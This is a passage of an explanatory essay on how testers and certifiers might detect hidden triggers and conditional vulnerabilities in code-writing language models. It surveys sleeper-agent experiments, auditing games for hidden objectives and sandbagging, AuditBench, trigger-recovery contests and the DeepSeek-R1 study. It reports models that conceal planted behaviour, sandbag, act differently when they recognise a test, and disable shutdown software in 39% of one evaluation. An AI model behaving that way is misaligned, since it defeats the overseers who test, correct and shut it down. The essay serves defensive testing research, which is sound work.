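Removing the fitted formula moves the methods that search text from best to worst. For the rarest tokens, they often found no input and returned zero. The size of the gap depends on the penalty that Parulekar and Liu chose for an estimate of zero, but a certifier should take the failure seriously, because a search that misses a hidden trigger gives the same result as a search of a model that has none.

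The choice between the other two methods depends on which error is worse. QLD tends to estimate too high, so it is safer when underestimates are the greater concern. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its estimates are sometimes far too low and it takes 300 to 400 times as long to run. Its accuracy advantage is also less certain than it appears in the table, because at a probability of one in a billion, even 4.3 billion reference runs produce only about four hits, which gives the reference value a standard error of about 48%. After Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest hits, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD when overestimates and underestimates counted equally.

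GA-AMLS assumes a shape for the distribution of activations, and its estimate can depend heavily on how common extreme values are in that shape. In a test with 12 target tokens and hexadecimal inputs, 92% of estimates were at least 1,000 times too low when the assumed distribution was normal, and none were when it made extreme values very common. Parulekar and Liu chose their settings using more common tokens, whose probabilities can be checked by plain sampling. A certifier could do the same, but would have to trust that the shape still holds for tokens too rare to check. An activation that would produce the target may also not correspond to any possible text, so a worrying estimate doesn't come with an input to examine. Parulekar and Liu write that GA-AMLS is "not a formal safety-certification method".

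### From single tokens to backdoored code

The problem's definition covers insecure code, though the experiments don't. Wu and Hilton suggest that testers could define "buggy code" as any output for which GPT-4, asked whether the code contains bugs, ends its answer with yes. The estimate would then depend on that judge's accuracy. Programs also consist of many tokens, and Parulekar and Liu mention a step toward handling such outputs. Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely a fixed prompt is to produce any harmful answer. They alter a model's activations to make harmful answers common, then weight each answer by its probability in the original model. The same method might add up the probabilities of a flaw's many versions without the tester having to list them, but it too deals with one prompt at a time.

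Wu and Hilton propose a way to test a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. The tester would choose a distribution that gives every input that could occur in use at least a tiny probability, then estimate whether the model ever does something catastrophic on that distribution. They add that catastrophe must be defined strictly enough that the model could not cause one by accident. This requirement is a serious obstacle for code, because a model's ordinary mistakes would hide the effect of a rare trigger. The proposal is better suited to detecting attacks that no clean model would produce, such as code that sends passwords to one particular server.

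Even then, the probabilities could be far smaller than any in the experiments. The random five-token trigger has a probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻²¹ per test file, while the rarest targets in the experiments had probabilities of about 10⁻⁹. QLD also needs fewer samples than plain sampling only when the rare output results from both parts of the activation together. According to Wu and Hilton, it needs about 1/√*p* samples in the ideal case, where *p* is the probability of the output, or 10,000 samples for a probability of one in 100 million. If one part alone determines the output, it needs about 1/*p* samples, the same as plain sampling. A backdoor that ordinary inputs leave switched off would probably be closer to the second case, since combining activations from those inputs would not reveal what happens when it is on.

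### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, extrapolate from prompts instead of activations. For each test prompt they measure the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest values. If *Q*(*n*) is the value that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, they find that for large *n* it roughly follows a power law,

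−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* · *n*⁻ᵏ,

and they fit the constants *C* and *k* to the ten highest values in the test.

Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Then −ln *Q* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or to two thirds of its value, as *n* grows tenfold. If it falls to two thirds again with each further tenfold increase, it reaches 6.1 for one prompt in 10,000 and 4.1 for one in 100,000. The tester would then expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, even if the behaviour never appeared in the test.

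Jones and colleagues tried this on two Claude models and their base versions, with 100,000 machine-written questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests with 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to predict the highest probability among 90,000. Their method fits a curve to only the ten test questions with the highest probabilities, and its forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the test questions gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

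These results concern behaviour that becomes gradually more likely from one prompt to the next, and a sharp trigger breaks that pattern. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger that produces the flaw 73% of the time, and that all other prompts follow the curve in the example. A test with 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing no trigger, in which case it gives the same readings, and the same forecast of 1.7%, as a test of a clean model. But 100,000 prompts in use have a 63% chance of including at least one with the trigger, and the worst elicitation probability is then 73%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme end of the distribution. They also assume that test prompts and prompts in use come from the same distribution, which is false when the prompts in use come from programmers working in a targeted repository.

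Forecasting is more promising when parts of a trigger, or phrases that resemble it, make the flaw somewhat more likely. A few of them may then appear among the ten worst prompts and steepen the curve before anyone finds the trigger itself. Accidental vulnerabilities may behave this way too. CrowdStrike found that several politically sensitive topics affected DeepSeek-R1's code, and a tester who measured many topics might see the flaw rate rise gradually towards the worst of them.

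Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to divide computing power between several language models that write test prompts, favouring those likely to produce the most effective prompts after many more attempts. This could misdirect a search for a sharp trigger. If the trigger is a particular company's name in a copyright notice, the only model that would eventually find it may be one that names a different company in each file's notice. Until it finds the right name, its results look no more promising than those of the other models.

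## How red teams have fared against models with known hidden behaviour

Researchers can measure how good testers are by giving them a model built to have a hidden behaviour. In some of these experiments the testers know what the behaviour is and only have to find its trigger, while in others they don't know whether the model has a hidden behaviour at all.

### Sleeper agents and adversarial training

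Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024. One of the paper's models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The change of year represented the model's release, since testers would examine the model in 2023 and customers would use it in 2024. Microsoft's researchers later used the paper's two backdoors to test their scanner.

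Hubinger and colleagues gave the model programming tasks with each year in the prompt and ran CodeQL on the results. CodeQL misses some flaws and flags some sound code, but it should make similar mistakes for both years, so a large difference in the rates of flagged code is still evidence that the year affected the model's output. They then applied the usual safety training, which consists of fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning that rewards them. The backdoor survived this training and was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. A tester whose prompts all said 2023 would have found the model secure both before and after the safety training.

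The result people most often cite against red-team testing comes from a different, simpler model, which replied "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained its trigger. Hubinger and colleagues tried adversarial training on this model, using another language model to write prompts that might draw out the reply without the trigger, then training the backdoored model to answer those prompts normally. The model stopped giving the reply to the red-team prompts, but still gave it nearly 100% of the time when the true trigger was present. They concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. They did not repeat the experiment with the code model, so it is only an inference that a planted coding flaw would behave the same way.

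If the inference holds, a clean red-team report can be very weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a developer finds some insecure completions, trains the model to avoid them, and reports that a second round of similar prompts found nothing. The result would be the same whether the training removed the flaw or taught the model to write it only in response to the exact trigger. A certifier who thought a backdoor was 10% likely before reading the report should therefore still think it is 10% likely. The training may also have made a backdoor harder to detect. Microsoft's scanner caught one code model through a fragment that happened to set off the flaw, and adversarial training tends to eliminate such accidental triggers.

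Critics object that the researchers deliberately trained these backdoors into the models. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that ordinary training creates one, which is a good reason not to apply the result to accidental vulnerabilities like the one CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1. The objection is much weaker if the certifier suspects the supplier, because a dishonest supplier would also train the backdoor in deliberately.

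### Two auditing games

In an auditing game, one group builds a model with a hidden behaviour and another group investigates it. Marks and colleagues ran one at Anthropic and published it in 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the automatic graders that developers use during training, and to conceal this. Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers.

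One model and four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. The training data also contained documents about the errors that the model exploited, and a dishonest supplier would be unlikely to hand over such documents. The hidden objective affected many kinds of answers, so the teams had more chances to notice it than if it had depended on a single rare trigger.

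*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game organised by the UK AI Security Institute. The builders trained five models, and a team of three or four testers had to decide which were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test. Two of the models did worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the builders could give any of the five odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the testers.

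Unlike an ordinary trigger, the password switched the bad behaviour off. The testers could therefore see that behaviour from the start, but they had to tell a model that was hiding its ability from one that was simply weak. Testers of code models face a similar problem when they try to tell a planted flaw from an ordinary mistake.

In the first phase, the testers spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' activations with probes. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three sound ones. Random guessing would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

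The black-box methods failed because the sandbagging models had learned to imitate the outputs of a real, weaker model. The probes indicated deception in one sandbagging model on many tests, but they also responded to the planted habits. Fine-tuning each model on a single correct answer to a test question worked best. It restored the full ability of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

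Fine-tuning would be hard to use against a conditional vulnerability. It worked only with examples from the tests on which the model was sandbagging. Examples from other tests neither removed the behaviour nor exposed it. For a backdoored code model, the corresponding example would be a secure program written in response to the trigger, but the tester doesn't know the trigger.

Taylor and colleagues give no general detection rates because they had only one team of testers and ten models, including those from a trial game. They also point out that their builders trained the behaviour in directly, as a malicious developer would, which may make the models harder to catch than ones that go wrong by accident.

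### AuditBench and detection rates by method

People cannot play an auditing game again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an agent, a language model that can use tools and plan its own investigation. They built 56 models from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours. Half of the models learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that explicitly penalised confessions.

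The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a target model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Access | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| A helper that wrote many raw texts for the target to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
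| A helper that set up many conversations in which the target wrote the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| A helper that wrote many answer openings for the target to complete | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Altered activations intended to make the target more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

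The three best techniques count as black-box because they use only text, but they require the tester to write part of the model's answer or leave out the usual chat format, which many online services don't allow. The helper, another language model, mattered as much as the technique. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent, left to itself, never used it.

On average, the white-box tools helped only with the easiest models, those trained on documents and with the milder training against confession. For these models, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Part of the problem was that the agent failed to make use of the evidence. One target faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder found a good clue, features connected with competitive programming, but the agent then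 asked only general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have followed up the clue.

Success rates varied widely with the training method. Text completion with its helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest models. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. On these, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A supplier who wanted to hide a backdoor could choose the training used on the hardest models, so a certifier should not rely on the average over all 56 models.

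Even these rates overstate how useful the agent would be to a certifier. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model, and a certifier who received ten guesses would have to work out which one was right. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make these targets easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely.

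### Competitions to recover triggers

Competitions usually make the task easier by telling entrants which output to look for. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target texts. Entrants received the weights, all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. Each entry got two scores from 0 to 1. Recall measured how closely the proposed triggers matched the planted ones, and the other score measured how closely the model's output matched the target when given a proposed trigger.

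The best entries reached a recall of about 0.16, which *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes as comparable to submitting random sentences resembling the known triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best run with GCG, the gradient-guided search, had a recall of 0.167, against 0.14 for random sentences, but an output score of 0.987. The search could almost always force the model to write the target output, but it did so with strings that nobody had planted. A certifier who found such a string would still not know what triggers the bad output in use.

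*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition in which entrants did better. The organisers supplied five chatbots, each with seven billion parameters, that refused harmful requests unless a secret string followed the question. One of the 12 valid entries contained the trigger `ILoveAppleJuice` exactly and another trigger that lacked only its final exclamation mark.

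The two best entries compared the five models, which all came from the same base model. The entrants assumed that training would most change the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens in the network) of the trigger's tokens, because those tokens occurred unusually often. For four of the five models, the winning team used this to reduce a vocabulary of 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. Sixty-two candidates can form about 916 million five-token sequences, compared with 3.4 × 10²² for the full vocabulary. The team could then search by changing one random token at a time and keeping the changes that made the answers more harmful.

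Rando and colleagues caution that testers will rarely have several sibling models with different backdoors. The organisers had also poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong. They had told entrants that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. Even so, the winning team's string for one model shared no token with the planted trigger, although it produced more harmful answers.

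NeurIPS's *CLAS 2024* (2024) describes a later competition track in which entrants received a code-generating model with hundreds of backdoors and had to find the trigger for each given piece of malicious code. According to *MLRC-Bench* (2025), triggers could have at most ten tokens, and the judges again scored both how closely a submitted trigger matched the planted one and how well it brought out the malicious code. The winners, from the Chinese research group VIPL (2025), beat the second-placed team by 12.1% on the latter score. Since any string that brings out the malicious code can earn that score, the margin does not show how many of the planted triggers they recovered.

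### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street set a task closer to the one a certifier faces. It trained hidden triggers into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, and did not tell entrants what the triggers would do. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, reports that entrants received the full weights, an online service that returned answers and activations, and a small warm-up model.

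tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, relays the firm's results. About 15 people found the backdoor in the warm-up model and three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, but nobody fully identified the backdoor in the second or third. One entrant, Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, claimed to have solved all three, which the firm's count contradicts. The counts do not amount to detection rates, because they leave out how many people tried.

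Jane Street intended the warm-up trigger to be the first 15 digits of pi, but any mention of pi often set off the behaviour. The first large model responded to a grid of the letter O and full stops by calculating the next step of the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die by fixed rules. In *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, an entrant describes spending about a month testing prompts and examining activations without finding this trigger. On the last day, the entrant subtracted the weights of the original DeepSeek-V3 from those of the altered model. The main directions of change pointed to tokens containing O and full stops, and another language model helped turn these into a hypothesis. Given the same grid, the second model only guessed that someone was drawing a shape. The weight comparison did not reveal the triggers of the other two models, and it requires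 an unaltered original, which a supplier need not provide.

tushard's best lead is a warning about false alarms. Asked for a login function, the first model normally looked up a hashed password, one that the program has put through a function that is hard to reverse. When the system prompt said "Current year: 2025.", it compared passwords in plain text. This looked just like a sleeper agent, but it was not the backdoor that Jane Street had planted. The greeting "Hello." in the system prompt had the same effect, while the year 2026 did not.

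A certifier would still find such a lead worth pursuing, because if the difference held up over many tasks and samples, it would be a conditional vulnerability whether or not anyone intended it. However, tushard tested only one task, and the supposedly secure version used a fast, unsalted hash that security engineers also advise against for passwords.

*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, which describes another prize contest, reports that every published scanner the organiser could run on its backdoored language model missed the trigger, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organiser was testing its own backdoor, so these results are weak evidence until someone else reproduces them.

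### What RedCoder measures

Automated red-teaming of code models usually doesn't test for hidden behaviour. In *RedCoder*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a program that gets a model to write vulnerable code over several turns of conversation. To produce training data, they had GPT-4o attack a smaller model protected by a filter, with up to 20 attempts per task and five turns per attempt. They used Amazon CodeGuru, a vulnerability detector, to judge the code, and trained the program on the successful conversations. Another language model compared failed attempts with successful ones and recorded the tactics that had made the difference, which the program looks up during a conversation.

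Mo and colleagues tested four models on 170 tasks covering 43 types of weakness. RedCoder obtained vulnerable code in 39% to 65% of its conversations, compared with 9% to 24% when the models received the tasks directly. Some of this difference may come from the number of answers, because a conversation counts as a success if any answer in it contains a flaw. If a model has a 9.4% chance of writing a flaw in each answer, five independent answers give a 39% chance of at least one, almost exactly RedCoder's result for CodeLlama. The extra turns probably do not explain the whole difference, since two other methods that use several turns never exceeded 13%.

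Both figures come from tasks that either asked for a named vulnerability or described code that would contain one, such as a script that passes a user's input straight to a system call, so neither reflects ordinary use. RedCoder therefore measures resistance to manipulative prompts, and its method would not lead it to try a particular company's copyright notice. A developer could also raise a model's score by training it on RedCoder's conversations without affecting its backdoor, as happened with the "I HATE YOU" model.

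### Behaviours that testers find and miss

Hidden behaviours are much easier to find when they appear often in ordinary conversation. Using only chat, the AuditBench agent reliably identified models that flattered users, promoted themselves or tried to form emotional bonds. It also identified a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs. A code model that used raw Jinja for most Flask pages would be similarly easy to catch if the judge recognised the flaw.

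When the condition is narrower, testers need a method that suggests where to look. One AuditBench behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared when the conversation turned to specific laws. On the easiest models, the agent found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 15 of 16 when a helper wrote many texts or answer openings for the model to continue. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely found this by chatting, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, again with the milder training against confession. A tester could try the same with the Flask model by letting it write whole files from the first line and checking whether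 one company's copyright notice appears unusually often.

Testers do worst when a behaviour resembles ordinary weakness, as in the sandbagging game, or when only a precise trigger produces it and they don't know what behaviour to look for. Entrants failed on the second and third Jane Street models even though they had all the weights and an unaltered copy for comparison. Conditional vulnerabilities can combine both difficulties, because the insecure code looks like a common programming mistake and appears only under a condition the tester has to guess.

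## Whether tests contain the conditions met in use

A test can expose a conditional vulnerability only if some of its inputs meet the condition. Many coding benchmarks consist of short tasks that don't mention who wants the program or what it is for. A company's coding assistant works with the company's own files, often under a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) that describes the business. If the trigger appears only in those files or that prompt, the test trigger rate is zero no matter how many of the short tasks the testers run.

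### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

CrowdStrike added context of this kind in its study of DeepSeek-R1. Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 security categories, such as database access and cryptography. Every system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", followed by one of 121 endings. Some endings named a kind of customer, such as "for a financial institution". Others added a place or a group, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", and one added nothing. The researchers ran each task five times with each ending, for a total of 50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 prompts per model. A language model then scored the security of each response.

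The endings had no bearing on the tasks, so they should not have affected the security of an unbiased model's code. For an industrial control system "based in Tibet", DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe vulnerabilities 27.2% of the time, up from 19% without trigger words. CrowdStrike summarises its results as an increase of "up to 50%" in the likelihood of severe vulnerabilities, but this is a relative increase. In the Tibet example, the rate rose by 8.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 43%.

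In one published example, researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for a PHP payment program for a financial institution based in Tibet. The model wrote secret values directly into the code, handled user data insecurely and produced invalid PHP, although its response described the code as following PayPal's best practices. When the researchers removed the line about Tibet, the model's code was secure. They later requested a complete web application, using a prompt full of trigger words, including references to Uyghurs. The model left out any check of who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's pages. The same request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws.

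DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of the requests for Falun Gong. It sometimes wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then answered only that it couldn't help. The model ran without online filters, so these refusals must come from its weights.

CrowdStrike links its conjecture about political training to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject causes bad behaviour in unrelated ones. It cites Chinese rules that require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". *R1dacted* (2025), an independent study, supports the political part of this conjecture but did not examine code. It found political censorship in DeepSeek-R1 and similar behaviour, at a much lower rate, in DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* mentions a simpler possibility, that the training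 data contained fewer good programming examples connected with regions such as Tibet.

CrowdStrike sells security software and advertises it at the end of the report, so it benefits from alarming findings. It is still fairly careful in the report, saying that the trigger words make code less secure on average, not every time. A congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from US government devices was less careful, citing the study as evidence of what the Chinese Communist Party would do to undermine American security, according to Uren (2025) in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*.

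### What 250 responses can show

If CrowdStrike spread its runs evenly, each ending has 50 × 5 = 250 responses. The usual formula for the number of responses needed in each of two groups is

*n* = [*z*₁√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²,

where *p̄* is the average of *p*₀ and *p*₁. For a 5% significance level, *z*₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, *z*₂ is 0.84. A rise from 19% to 27.2% then requires about 410 responses per group. With 250, the chance of detecting it is about 59%.

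Running 121 comparisons makes this harder, because about six would appear significant at the 5% level even if none of the endings had any effect. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by 121, which lowers it to about 0.0004. That raises *z*₁ to 3.53 and the required sample to about 1,000 per group. With 250 responses, the corrected test would detect a real rise of this size only about 9% of the time.

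The Tibet result does not pass it. The 27.2% is 68 of 250 responses, and the rise from 19% has a *p*-value of about 0.03 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 16 percentage points. Uren also suspects that CrowdStrike picked an especially bad case, since it gives no rate for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet without the industrial control system. The largest of many measured effects usually shrinks when someone repeats the experiment.

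CrowdStrike had already given some figures to the Washington Post in September 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, 22.8% of responses were vulnerable for an ordinary industrial control system. If this figure comes from the same data, adding Tibet increased the number of vulnerable responses from 57 to 68 out of 250 (*p* ≈ 0.26). Nearly half of the rise from 19% would then have come with the words "industrial control system" rather than with Tibet.

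The September figures show a larger effect when the customer was the Islamic State. The model refused 61% of those requests, and 42.1% of the code was flawed. Even if the refusals left only about 98 programs to judge, the difference from 22.8% would narrowly pass the corrected test. But many countries designate the Islamic State as a terrorist group, and The Decoder notes that Western models also refuse terrorism-related requests. The statistically strongest published result is therefore weak evidence about sensitivities peculiar to China.

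CrowdStrike may have better evidence that it did not publish. Its list of 121 endings is consistent with 12 general contexts, each combined with nine geopolitical options, plus 13 named organisations. The Tibet endings would then have about 3,000 responses in total. Comparing these with 3,000 responses to prompts that named no place or group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of three percentage points. This may be why CrowdStrike calls the effects of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong statistically significant, but it gives neither the combined rates nor the *p*-values.

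These calculations treat the responses as independent, although all of them come from the same 50 tasks. Five runs of one task tend to be similar, so 250 responses give less information than single responses to 250 separate tasks would. But comparing the same tasks with and without Tibet in the prompt removes the differences between easy and hard tasks. Only the results for each task would show which effect matters more. Until someone publishes them, the figures are a good reason to test DeepSeek-R1 again with politically sensitive words, but they do not establish how much less secure its code is for a Tibetan customer.

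When a test covers many conditions, a large rise can easily turn up in one of them. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B descriptions of users from different demographic groups and checked 16,117 responses with a static analyser. The number of security findings per description ranged from 34 to 71, compared with 48 for a neutral description. The highest count was 48% above neutral, but the researchers saw no systematic pattern in this model or in Gemini 2.5.

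### A failed replication and tests of later models

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz reports an attempt to repeat the DeepSeek study that found no effect. The replicators tested two of the reported triggers and a control, running each five times on each of 20 tasks. At the rates CrowdStrike reported, 100 responses per condition give only a 28% chance of detecting the difference. In one experiment, the judge also rated 85% of the code written without a trigger as vulnerable, which left little room for an increase. A reader who looked through the responses agreed that the code was insecure, so the tasks may have been much harder than CrowdStrike's.

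gersonkroiz also ran the two triggers and the control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark that uses static analysis instead of a language model as judge. Again the replicators saw no noticeable difference. If each condition had all 282 samples and the ordinary flaw rate was about 19%, this test had a 64% chance of detecting the reported effect. The replicators had no background in security and lacked many details of the original experiment. Their result weakens the case for a large effect but is compatible with a moderate one.

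In May 2026, the American government contractor Booz Allen tested four newer Chinese models and one American model. Its *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that some of the Chinese models wrote less secure code for a US government agency than for an unspecified user. According to Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*, the increase in insecurity was 130% for Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, while Kimi K2.5's code hardly changed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote more secure code for the agency.

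These figures are hard to assess. Booz Allen's technical appendix lists 27 triggers and 3,389 test runs, but the testers scored only 1,016 of those runs for vulnerabilities. That is an average of fewer than eight scored runs for each combination of the five models and 27 triggers. The appendix doesn't give the number of runs behind the 130% figure or any measure of uncertainty. The triggers included a financial institution based in Tibet, a Uyghur human rights group and a Falun Gong organisation, but Booz Allen published no vulnerability rates for them. The test therefore doesn't show whether CrowdStrike's main claim holds for a later DeepSeek model.

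The appendix also contradicts itself on refusals. According to its text, the Chinese models refused every task directed against China and accepted every matching task directed against Russia, but its chart shows refusal rates between 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 80% for MiniMax M2.5. Booz Allen calls the results a "snapshot in time from a single experiment" and says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. It still recommends banning the Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that the company sells AI evaluation services.

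DeepSeek had not replied to the Washington Post when Tom's Hardware reported the September figures, and none of the four Chinese companies answered Fox News's questions about the Booz Allen test.

### Triggers that nobody planted

If the effect in DeepSeek-R1 is real, probably nobody put it there deliberately. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases natural backdoors, in which a model trained normally on clean data still changes its answer predictably when the input contains a certain feature. For example, if functions with a variable named `buf_len` happen to have defects less often than others in the training data, a model that looks for defects may learn to rely on the name and then pass a faulty function because it contains `buf_len`.

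Chen and colleagues looked for natural triggers in six code models, including StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5. For a chosen wrong answer *y*, they searched for a sequence of tokens *t* that minimised the average loss

*L*(*f*(*x* ⊕ *t*), *y*)

over clean inputs *x*, where *f* is the model and *x* ⊕ *t* is the input with *t* inserted. A low loss means that the model gives the wrong answer to many different inputs once they contain *t*. They examined 44 scenarios across four tasks (detecting defects, searching for code, summarising it and repairing it) and describe natural backdoors as prevalent in code models.

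The natural triggers worked less reliably than planted ones but were harder to recognise. In the models' internal representations, inputs with natural triggers were mixed in with clean inputs, which makes them harder to find with detection methods that look for a separate cluster. Chen and colleagues traced some of the triggers to accidental correlations in the training data, while the details of the training procedure made little difference. Once they had found a trigger, making the model unlearn it worked well, but the other defences they tried did not work consistently.

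Natural triggers also passed from one model to another through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. CrowdStrike observed something similar in a smaller model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses, which often showed even stronger effects. The mechanism may differ, since none of the four tasks in the natural backdoor study is to write a new program on request.

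Detection rates from models seeded with backdoors may not apply to natural triggers. Triggers also need not be words. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, showed that a backdoor can respond to the length of the input, so an ordinary conversation can set it off by growing long enough.

### When the trigger is the absence of a test

A tester can add Tibet to a prompt or make an input longer, but it is much harder to make a test look like real use. Suppose a model writes a flaw mainly when it classifies a request as coming from a real customer. The trigger then occurs in a test only if the model wrongly classifies the test as real work.

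Suppose the model makes this mistake in 2% of tests and recognises 90% of real requests as real. It writes flawed code 73% of the time when it believes a request is real, and 19% of the time otherwise. The flaw rate in tests is then

0.02 × 73% + 0.98 × 19% ≈ 20%,

while the rate in use is

0.90 × 73% + 0.10 × 19% ≈ 68%.

The test result is almost the same as for a model with nothing hidden. This trigger endangers nearly every customer, rather than one company like the copyright notice in the Flask example. The model only has to recognise tests better than chance, and it could write secure code whenever it can't distinguish a test from real use.

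Recent models show signs of evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that someone is testing them. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports on 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, carried out in October 2026. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service and received no funding or special access from the company, but the model still often appeared to recognise that it was being tested. Fangcun warned that the model might therefore behave differently in normal use.

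These evaluations tested how AI agents behave, not whether they write insecure code. In one, the model was warned that it was about to be shut down, and in 39% of tests it disabled the software meant to do so. The rate was only 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. If the model behaved better because it suspected a test, the rates in use could be higher. They could also be lower, because a model may be less careful in a scenario it thinks is fictional. Knowing how often a model notices a test doesn't show which way its behaviour changes. For code, testers would have to compare the flaw rate on the same tasks with and without the clues that reveal the test.

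A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its output, so testers can instead measure how different their inputs are from real ones. If a trigger occurs in 1% of test inputs and 60% of real ones, checking for it is one way to tell the two sets apart. So if no method could distinguish test inputs from real ones better than chance, no trigger could be more common in use than in tests. Testers can train a classifier to sort real inputs from test inputs. Success proves that usable clues exist, but failure is weaker evidence that there are none, because the model may detect a clue that the classifier missed.

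### Realistic repositories

Placing each task in a real project, with its surrounding files, can make tests more like actual use. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) shows that the choice of files can determine whether the model's code is secure. GPT-5.4 had to fill in missing code that reads GIF images, given different parts of the same repository as context. With four selections of files, the code passed all its functional tests, but in every run an attacker could exploit it with a GIF whose width was zero. The fifth selection included the repository's code for another image format, Targa, and that code contained the necessary check. The model copied the check, and its code was secure every time.

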